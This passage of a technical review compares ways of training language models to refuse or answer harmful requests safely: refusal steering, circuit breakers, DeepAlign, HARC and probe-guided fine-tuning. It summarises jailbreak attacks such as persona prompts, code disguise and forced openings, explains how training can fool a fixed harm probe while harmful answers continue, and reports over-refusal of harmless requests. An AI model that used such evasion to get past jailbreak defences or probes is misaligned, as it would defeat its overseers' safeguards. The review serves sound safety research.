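Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so Llama must already have been able to explain its refusals and suggest alternatives. Fine-tuning on such answers might mainly make it do so by default. But the alternative direction was derived from two sets of refusals, so the experiment did not test answers that help safely without refusing. The leaks also suggest a risk in longer answers, which have more room for dangerous details. Adding the same vector to every request cannot control which details the model leaves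 out.

### Different ways of declining

Other steering experiments also separate the decision to decline from the way a model declines. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests and responses to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of the directions still increased refusals in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed more in the kind of reply they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information.

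Removing the safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined 30% to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that the directions for declining due to lack of knowledge and for declining due to safety also affected the reason the model gave. These results are consistent with both kinds of refusal sharing a tendency to decline, with more specific information shaping the reply. A safe completion might use the specific information without the tendency to decline, but neither study tested this.

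Suppressing refusal does not by itself produce a good answer. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models responded to posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Refusing to engage with such a post can itself be a safety failure. They calculated a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, none of them about suicide. Their results suggest that models may use the same direction when they refuse to engage with these posts.

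Suppressing that direction in two models made them engage more often but did not reliably make their responses safer, and sometimes made them riskier. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had a similar effect, but giving them instructions for responding, in a protocol developed with clinicians, consistently reduced both refusals and risk.

Goel and colleagues changed prompts and internal states, not weights, and used another language model to grade the responses. Their results still show that a model can recognize harm but fail to use that recognition in its response, even when it doesn't refuse. Training on rewritten answers could improve how the model uses that recognition without changing the recognition itself.

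### What should carry over

The finding most likely to carry over to rewritten answers is that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers measured this before any safety training, so it can't depend on which safe answers a developer uses later. Training on refusals and training on rewritten answers both start with a model that makes this distinction, so neither has to improve recognition of harm before it can change behaviour.

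Harmful knowledge should also survive training on rewritten safe responses, perhaps even more than it survives refusal training. A model can refuse a question about burglary without using anything it knows about locks, but explaining how to secure a house, or what to do when locked out, requires much of the knowledge a burglar would want. Training on such answers therefore favors keeping that knowledge available.

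Safety learned from rewritten answers may also be easy to undo. In the refusal experiments, a small amount of training on harmful data was often enough to bring harmful answers back, and supervised training on rewritten answers, like refusal training, doesn't directly penalise harmful continuations. But it does train the model to stay safe through a whole answer, which might make it more robust once an answer is under way. Training on refusals that begin partway through harmful answers had this effect on Llama-2.

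### What may not carry over

Findings about where refusals form are much less likely to apply to rewritten safe responses, because a detailed safe answer depends less on its first few words than a refusal does. The MLPs' increased contribution to refusal may also be specific to models that learn to produce a small set of words. Pruning the weights that produce "I can't help with that" might have little effect on a model that answers safely in other ways.

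In OLMo-3, refusals depended on the level of harm but little on other moral content. A detailed safe answer also has to suit the type of harm, so training on rewritten answers could make the response depend more on information about the type. Qwen2 already encoded this information, and the change could occur even if a harm probe scored the same before and after training.

Such training might also change recognition itself, in either direction. The need for detail could sharpen the model's representation of harm. But refusals make the target answers for harmful and harmless requests as different as possible, while rewritten answers to both are helpful and informative, so the loss puts less pressure on the model to separate the two kinds of request. A probe for whether a request is harmful could therefore become slightly less accurate, while a probe for the type of harm became more accurate.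 No experiment has yet tested these predictions directly, so the apparent stability of recognition in refusal-trained models is weak evidence about models trained on rewritten answers.

### Safe answers without refusal words

Even if the internal changes were the same, the usual measures might not detect them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, includes a response type it calls partial compliance, which gives general information that the user cannot act on, without phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Many safe completions would fit this description.

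The refusal-writing score compares the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words. In an example with invented probabilities, three models are about to answer the question about the neighbour's house.

| Model | Refusal words | Compliance words | Other words | Refusal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | −2.1 |
| Trained on refusals | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3.8 |
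| Trained on rewritten answers | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 | −2.0 |

The model trained on rewritten answers might begin with "Entering a house without permission is a crime" and then give safe advice. Its score is almost the same as the base model's, so the measure would not detect the change.

The word lists can also misclassify a response as compliance or as a refusal. "Here" is on Weng and colleagues' compliance list, so "Here is what to do if your neighbour needs help" would count as compliance. "I" is on the refusal list, so "I can explain how to secure your own door" would count as a refusal.

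*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tests a way to protect models during harmful fine-tuning. It measures the probability of 22 refusal openings and tracks the model's harmfulness direction. Measuring refusal openings would be of little use for safe completions, but researchers can calculate a harmfulness direction however the model responds. The refusal direction is harder to adapt, because a model that rarely refuses provides few refused requests to average.

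One replacement for the word lists would compare whole answers. If y is a safe answer with n tokens and z is a harmful answer with m tokens, researchers could calculate

safety preference = (1/n) log p(y | request) − (1/m) log p(z | request)

Dividing each answer's score by its length keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they have more tokens. The result would still depend on which answers are used, since a model may score a differently worded safe answer higher. Researchers would need several examples of each kind of answer, along with human or automated ratings of the answers the model writes itself.

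Yuan and colleagues trained a matched pair of models, one on refusals and one on safe completions, which would suit a direct test. Researchers with access to the internal states of both models, and of the model they started from, could probe the states at the end of each request for whether it is harmful and what type of harm it involves. They could then copy the starting model's states at the words of the request into each trained model. If the refusal-trained model still refused but the safe-completion model began to include dangerous details, that would suggest safe completion relies on changes in how the model represents the request. Both models also went through reinforcement learning, so isolating the effect of rewritten answers would require another pair trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

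## Training the internal representations directly

A model can reach a low loss on output text with many different sets of internal states. Representation-level training narrows the range of possible states by computing the loss on the states themselves. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents this as a way to shape what models represent as well as what they write. This kind of training should therefore be the most likely to change how a model recognises harm.

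### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argue that refusal training does not remove the internal states that produce harmful text, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. However an attacker words a request, the attack succeeds only if the model enters those states. Zou and colleagues therefore train the model so that its text generation breaks down when it enters them.

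Their method needs two data sets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, both written by a model without safety restrictions. The retain set contains text on which the model should not change: ordinary conversations, XSTest requests and, for Llama-3, refusals of harmful requests. Because Llama-3 usually refuses, a harmful request could put it in a refusing state even when a harmful answer follows. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues included harmful answers without the requests that prompted them.

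During training, two models read the same text. One is the original, which stays frozen. The other is a copy with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training can change. If u is the original model's state at some layer and token, and u′ is the copy's state at the same place, the two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(u′, u)), on the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖u′ − u‖, on the retain set

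The two models start out identical, so the cosine between their states is 1. The rerouting loss reaches zero once the copy's state is perpendicular to the original's, and turning it further doesn't lower the loss. The retain loss is the distance between the two states, so any change to the copy's state on ordinary text raises it.

At step t of T, the total loss is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

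For Llama-3, α was 10, so the weight on the loss that disrupts harmful states fell linearly from 10 to 5 during training, while the weight on the loss that keeps other states intact rose from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Neither loss includes a target answer, so training doesn't teach the model what to write instead of the harmful text.

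They tested the models on plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack.

| Measure | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, average of ten settings | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Harmful requests answered after a forced opening | 95.0% → 4.9% | 84.9% → 3.3% |
| Conversation quality (out of 10) | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
| Knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4% → 65.4% | 68.8% → 68.3% |
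| Harmless real requests refused | 2.0% → 3.4% | 2.2% → 6.2% |

A Mistral model trained to resist one attack still answered 31.7% of harmful requests on average, and it scored only 6.00 for conversation quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues later found in *Align in Depth* (2025) that circuit breakers were much weaker against some attacks.

### Better recognition or disrupted states?

Zou and colleagues gave Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer, before and after the training, and compared the two versions' states token by token. At layer 5, below the layers where they had applied the loss, the states barely differed. From layer 10 upwards, the cosine between the two versions changed sharply while the model was still processing the supplied opening. The state vectors also often became much longer, although the rerouting loss depends only on their direction. In one test on Mistral, with a key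 word disguised, the disruption began only after the model had started generating its answer. Zou and colleagues describe this as common under attack, with the model beginning a harmful answer and then producing meaningless text before it reveals anything useful.

The extra length suggests how a model could meet the rerouting loss cheaply. Suppose the original state is (1, 0) and training adds (0, 100). The cosine between the old and new states is then

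1 / √(1² + 100²) ≈ 0.01

The loss is almost zero, even though the original component is still there. Later layers rescale each state to a standard size before processing it, which would shrink that component to about a hundredth of its former strength. Those layers could make little use of it, but a newly trained probe might still detect it. Zou and colleagues did not test whether this happens, but it would be consistent with both the changed direction and the extra length.

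Circuit breaking depends on some recognition of harm, because the model has to disrupt its states on harmful text and leave them alone elsewhere. A second experiment suggests that the original models already had most of the information needed to tell the two apart. Zou and colleagues trained a probe on the original model's states over its answers, using the same two data sets and leaving the model's weights unchanged. If the probe flagged any token, the software stopped the answer and replaced it with a refusal. They chose the probe's threshold so that false alarms were about as common as with circuit breakers. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over plain requests and four attacks.

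| Protection | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

The linear probe alone stopped about three quarters of the harmful answers. This somewhat overstates the probe's effectiveness, since the attackers did not know to evade it. Still, the model already contained the information needed to detect harmful answers before circuit breaking, and much of the gain came from acting on that information.

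The training doesn't seem to rely on a single general concept of harm. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3 on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strongest within that category. Training on broad categories, such as illegal activities, protected against other categories better than training on narrow ones, such as cybercrime. This fits the finding that Qwen2's harmfulness directions differ between categories. However, circuit breakers in Mistral depended less on the category.

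Circuit breaking is therefore best described as disrupting the internal states that produce harmful text. It may also have improved the model's ability to recognize harm, but Zou and colleagues did not compare how well a probe could detect harm from the model's internal states before and after training.

### DeepAlign and rewritten answers

Zhang and colleagues' method, DeepAlign, comes closer to safe-response fine-tuning because it gives the model a safe answer to move towards. They based it on a diagnosis of what goes wrong during a jailbreak. Linear probes on Llama-3's internal state at the end of the prompt separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. When they disguised both kinds of request in the same way, the probes' accuracy fell to about 80%.

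They then placed probes at each token of the answer. The probes became less accurate after the point where the answers turned concretely harmful, even though a harmful answer should become easier to recognise as more of it is written. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training doesn't teach a model to use its own text as evidence of harm, probably because few training examples begin harmfully and end safely.

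To make such examples, they have a model rewrite each harmful request into a harmless one with similar wording. "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" might become "How do I get into my own house without a key?" The model they are training answers the new question, and a separate classifier removes any question-answer pair that is still unsafe. Each remaining answer serves as the safe answer to the original request. The model wrote it without seeing the harmful request, so the answer doesn't have to mention the danger or explain why breaking in is wrong, as a good safe completion might.

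For each example, they join the harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and the safe answer without its first token. They compare three states:

- u′ is the trained model's state on this mixed text.
- u_harm is the frozen original model's state on the same text.
- u_safe is the frozen model's state on the rewritten request and its answer.

The training direction and loss are

d = u_safe − u_harm

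detoxify loss = −α cos(u′, d) over the last few harmful tokens − β cos(u′, d) over the safe answer

Here α and β are constants that balance the two parts. The first part prepares the model to switch to safe text, and the second helps it continue safely despite the harmful words before it. The loss covers only the last few harmful tokens because the model needs the earlier ones to detect what it has been writing. A retain loss keeps the model's states on harmless conversations pointing in their original directions. Zhang and colleagues read the states after the last of the model's 32 layers and trained layers 21 to 30.

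The target, d, is the difference between two states, so it is zero wherever they agree. For example, if u_safe is (1, 1) and u_harm is (1, −1), then d is (0, 2). The loss is then lowest when the first coordinate is zero, even though that coordinate may carry information the model needs to write sensible text. Zhang and colleagues suspect something similar, because about 0.5% of the trained model's responses contained nonsensical tokens.

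Across six attacks on Llama-3, DeepAlign reduced the average success rate from about 65% to 2.4%. An attack aimed at the layers that DeepAlign trains succeeded on at most 7 of 100 requests. In a test of ordinary helpfulness, a grader preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's in 29.6% of cases, compared with 30.1% before training. The trained model refused 10.1% of harmless questions that sound harmful, down from 11.9% before training, while the circuit-broken Llama-3 refused 53.7%. Zou and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 6.2% on ordinary conversations after circuit breaking, so the rate depends heavily on which harmless requests researchers test.

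After DeepAlign training, probes also separated harmful from harmless answers better at later tokens. This is the best evidence from any of these methods that recognition itself improved, but it is limited because the loss directly trains the model to separate these states. The trained layers can also use only the information that reaches them from layer 20, which did not change. Training may therefore have made that information easier to read from the current token without adding any.

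### Safe answers compared with a loss on states

Zhang and colleagues tested rewritten answers and the loss on internal states separately. This helps show whether evidence from refusal training applies to rewritten answers. They trained Llama-3 with an ordinary text loss on either refusals or rewritten answers. In another experiment, they kept the loss on internal states but took the safe states from refusals. The table shows the success rates of two attacks, one that disguises requests as programming tasks and one that alters the model's internal states.

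| Training | Disguise as code | Altered internal states |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original safety training | 89.8% | 66.9% |
| Text loss, refusals | 87.7% | 15.4% |
| Text loss, rewritten answers | 63.8% | 7.7% |
| Loss on states, refusals | 0% | 63.1% |
| Loss on states, rewritten answers | 0% | 7.9% |

The loss on internal states stopped the attack that disguises requests as code, whether the model was trained on refusals or rewritten answers. Against attacks that alter the internal states, it helped only with rewritten answers, which also did better than refusals under the loss on text. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that if all safe responses depend on one direction, an attacker can disable them by removing it, while varied answers leave no single direction to remove.

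The comparison is not clean because the models trained with the text loss saw only harmful requests, so they may have learned to give the same kind of answer to everything. The loss on states came with a retain loss that prevented this. Zhang and colleagues did not expect the text-trained models to work well on ordinary tasks. Even so, when both used a text loss, rewritten answers made the model more robust than refusals did, which suggests that the two kinds of answer lead to different internal changes. These experiments do not show whether recognition changed, because Zhang and colleagues did not report probes for the text-trained models.

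Another test shows why low attack success is not enough. When the model was trained without the retain loss, all the attacks failed, but the model produced nonsense for every request and so won none of the comparisons on ordinary ones.

### Tying harmfulness to refusal

The method in *HARC* starts from the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of successful jailbreak. Giving the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewording the request suppressed only the harm signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both.

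They then calculated corresponding directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's answers. Under the persona and rewording attacks, the harm signal was strong again once the model was writing. This does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that harmful answers become harder to recognise, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared harmful answers with harmless ones given under the same disguise, token by token. In *HARC*, the harmless examples had no disguise, and the researchers plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked. A harm signal could be strong by that measure and still be a poor way to tell disguised harmful answers from disguised harmless ones.

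If harm remains recognisable, training could make the model act on it. Let p be the cosine between the state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and r the cosine between the state at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For a chosen margin m, the losses are

harmful request: max(0, m − p) + max(0, m − r)

harmless request: max(0, p) + max(0, r)

If the margin were 0.5, for example, a harmful request with p = 0.6 and r = 0.1 would have a loss of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and only the refusal signal would have to rise. If a jailbreak had also suppressed the harm signal, both would have to rise. No term in the formula links p to r, so they become tied only because training raises both on harmful inputs and lowers both on harmless ones. The same losses apply to the directions in the answer. The full method also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on harmless requests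 and adds an ordinary text loss on refusals, so HARC trains the model's outputs as well as its representations.

The researchers chose up to four layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions were most distinct (layers 25 to 28 in Llama). They recalculated the directions every 200 steps because the model changed during training. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks, the share of harmless XSTest requests refused, and an average score on five tests of general ability.

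| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks / harmless refused / ability | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks / harmless refused / ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% / 10.9% / 0.668 | 63.2% / 9.1% / 0.714 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7% / 23.9% / 0.647 | 25.7% / 33.9% / 0.630 |
| DPO | 6.7% / 48.8% / 0.645 | 32.4% / 16.5% / 0.703 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% / 11.3% / 0.666 | 50.9% / 5.7% / 0.701 |
| HARC | 9.2% / 3.5% / 0.670 | 13.3% / 2.6% / 0.717 |
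| HARC and DPO | 1.5% / 10.0% / 0.660 | 26.0% / 5.7% / 0.711 |

On Llama, DPO stopped more attacks than HARC but refused almost half of the harmless requests. On Qwen, HARC was better on all three measures. Combining the two methods gave the strongest protection on Llama, but on Qwen it let attacks succeed twice as often as HARC alone did. The DPO model was trained on different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss.

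Supervised fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it used the same requests and refusals as HARC. HARC was safer than fine-tuning on both models and refused far fewer harmless requests. Some of that advantage could come from HARC's penalty for changing predictions on harmless requests, which fine-tuning lacked. Training internal states also doesn't guarantee a useful model. RepBend, which also trains them, refused 88% of the harmless requests on Llama and all of them on Qwen.

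After HARC training, reworded harmful requests activated the harmfulness direction, which they had not done before. This looks like a real change in recognition, since the model now represents reworded requests more like plainly harmful ones, but the loss trains the same quantity used as evidence. The harmfulness and refusal directions also became more alike in the trained layers, so it is harder to tell a high reading on one from a high reading on the other. Testing a newly trained probe on disguised harmful and harmless requests would give more convincing evidence.

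The code disguise remained difficult. Its success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen, and the requests still looked harmless internally. The researchers' explanation is that the gradient shrinks when a state has little of either direction in it. That doesn't follow from their loss. The gradient of cos(u, v) with respect to the state u has length

sin θ / ‖u‖

where θ is the angle between u and v, so it is largest when the two are perpendicular. A likelier reason is that the training data contained plain harmful requests, and the disguised ones had too little in common with them for the learned change to apply. The researchers' broader conclusion still seems right: HARC strengthens a harm signal that the model already has and does not build one where it is missing.

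### Training against probes

Probe-guided fine-tuning uses a harm probe as the training signal. The researchers behind *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* began with two models that readily answer harmful requests: a Llama-3-8B whose refusal direction they had removed, and an early Mistral-7B that had never learned to refuse. At each step, the model writes answers to harmful and harmless requests, and a probe gives every token a score z, which is positive if the token looks harmful. The loss for each token is

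max(0, 1 + z)

A token with a score of 2 contributes 3, one with a score of −0.4 contributes 0.6, and one at −1 or below contributes nothing. A second term penalises changes to the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, and no term specifies a safe answer.

The researchers first kept the probe fixed. Its loss fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers. Their internal states for harmful and harmless text had moved in the same direction, far enough for the harmful ones to cross the probe's boundary. Suppose harmful text scores 1 and harmless text scores −1. Shifting both scores by −3 gives −2 and −4, which brings the loss to zero but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

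When the researchers instead updated the probe after every step, shifting all the states no longer worked, because the probe's boundary moved with them. This time, the models' behaviour changed. The table gives a harmfulness score for answers to 40 requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a willing and useful harmful answer.

| Training | Mistral: plain request | Mistral: forced opening | Llama-3: plain request | Llama-3: forced opening |
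|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DPO, 750 pairs | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| DPO, 5,000 pairs | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Fixed linear probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Sixteen updated non-linear probes | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Training with the updated probes beat DPO throughout this table, but it used unpaired answers, whereas DPO used paired ones. When both methods used the same pairs on Mistral, probe-guided training balanced safety and general ability better at 500 to 1,000 pairs, and DPO caught up at 5,000. On Llama, DPO did best against one further attack, which adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. That result is weak evidence, because the attack lowered even the untrained model's harmfulness score from 0.76 to 0.34.

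Responses that were low in harmfulness weren't always good answers. At most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints were explicit refusals. Some responses changed the subject to something harmless, and others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama took "bomb" to mean an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, were broken text, much as with circuit breakers. Tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following barely detect this failure, because they contain no harmful requests. The same method did produce coherent answers when applied to dishonesty in a larger reasoning model, so it doesn't always lead to broken text.

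As usually measured, recognition of harm barely changed. New linear probes trained on the final models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, even though the direction of the harm signal had rotated. The researchers consider this good for monitoring, since a refitted probe can still detect harm. But the probe's accuracy is a poor indicator of whether training has worked, because the models trained against fixed probes had AUCs in the same range and still gave harmful answers.

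### How the four methods compare

The researchers tested the four methods on different models, attacks and grading scales, so the table compares their effects without ranking them.

| | Circuit breakers | DeepAlign | HARC | Probe-guided fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the loss covers | States on harmful text, without a target answer | States on harmful text followed by a rewritten safe answer | Harmfulness and refusal directions, and refusal text | Probe scores on the model's own answers |
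| Recognition of harm | Needed, but not measured before and after | Easier to read late in harmful answers | Stronger signal for some disguised requests | About as readable as before, in a new direction |
| Robustness gained | Large in the original tests, weaker later | Large against six attacks | Large, except against disguise as code | Large, with no test against attacks designed for it |
| Cost in usefulness | Broken text, and many refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful | Occasional nonsense | Little measured loss | Broken or evasive answers to harmful requests |

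DeepAlign and HARC each offer some evidence of improved recognition of harm, but in both cases the loss directly trained the internal states that the researchers measured. Circuit breakers and probe-guided fine-tuning greatly reduced harmful answers but were not shown to improve recognition. Training on internal states can therefore change mainly how a model responds, just as training on text can.

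### Is representation-level training deeper?

In terms of layers, training internal states directly is closer to training on text than it sounds. DeepAlign uses the final layer's state, which is little more than one matrix multiplication away from the token scores. HARC trains Llama at layers 25 to 28 of 32. A text loss also sends gradients through all these layers. A loss on states adds control over parts of the state that don't affect the next word but may affect later ones.

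There is better evidence that these methods work further into an answer. Circuit breakers, DeepAlign and probe-guided training all apply their losses well past the opening words, and all three made models much harder to attack with a forced or harmful beginning. But Qi and colleagues had obtained a similar benefit without training on internal states, using a loss on the output text and adding refusals that begin partway through harmful answers.

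Training can also satisfy a loss on internal states through a narrow change. The clearest example is the fixed probe, where a single shift applied to all the states satisfied the probe and left the harmful behaviour in place. In circuit breaking, adding a single large vector could satisfy the rerouting loss without removing the original information. Updating the probe prevents the simplest change of this kind, but even an updated probe measures only the differences it can detect in its training examples. How broad the change is depends as much on the data and the measurement as on where researchers compute the loss.

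If representation-level training is deeper, in the sense of harder to remove, later fine-tuning should disturb it less. The results are mixed. Removing the refusal direction raised ordinary Llama-3's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by no more than 0.07. Those models rarely refuse, however, so removing the refusal direction could have little effect on them. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo HARC, and the researchers suspect that its changes are easy to reverse because they are confined to so few directions.

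Fine-tuning on harmless data was enough to undo the safety gains from probe-guided training. After fine-tuning on 400 ordinary conversations, the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained with sixteen updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of ordinary Llama-3, which had conventional safety training, stayed at about 0.12. When a fifth of the conversations were harmful, both models became unsafe, with scores of 0.66 and 0.86. The probe-trained model had learned its safety in at most 50 steps, through a small adapter added to a model that had stopped refusing harmful requests, so the difference may reflect the amount of training as well as the kind.
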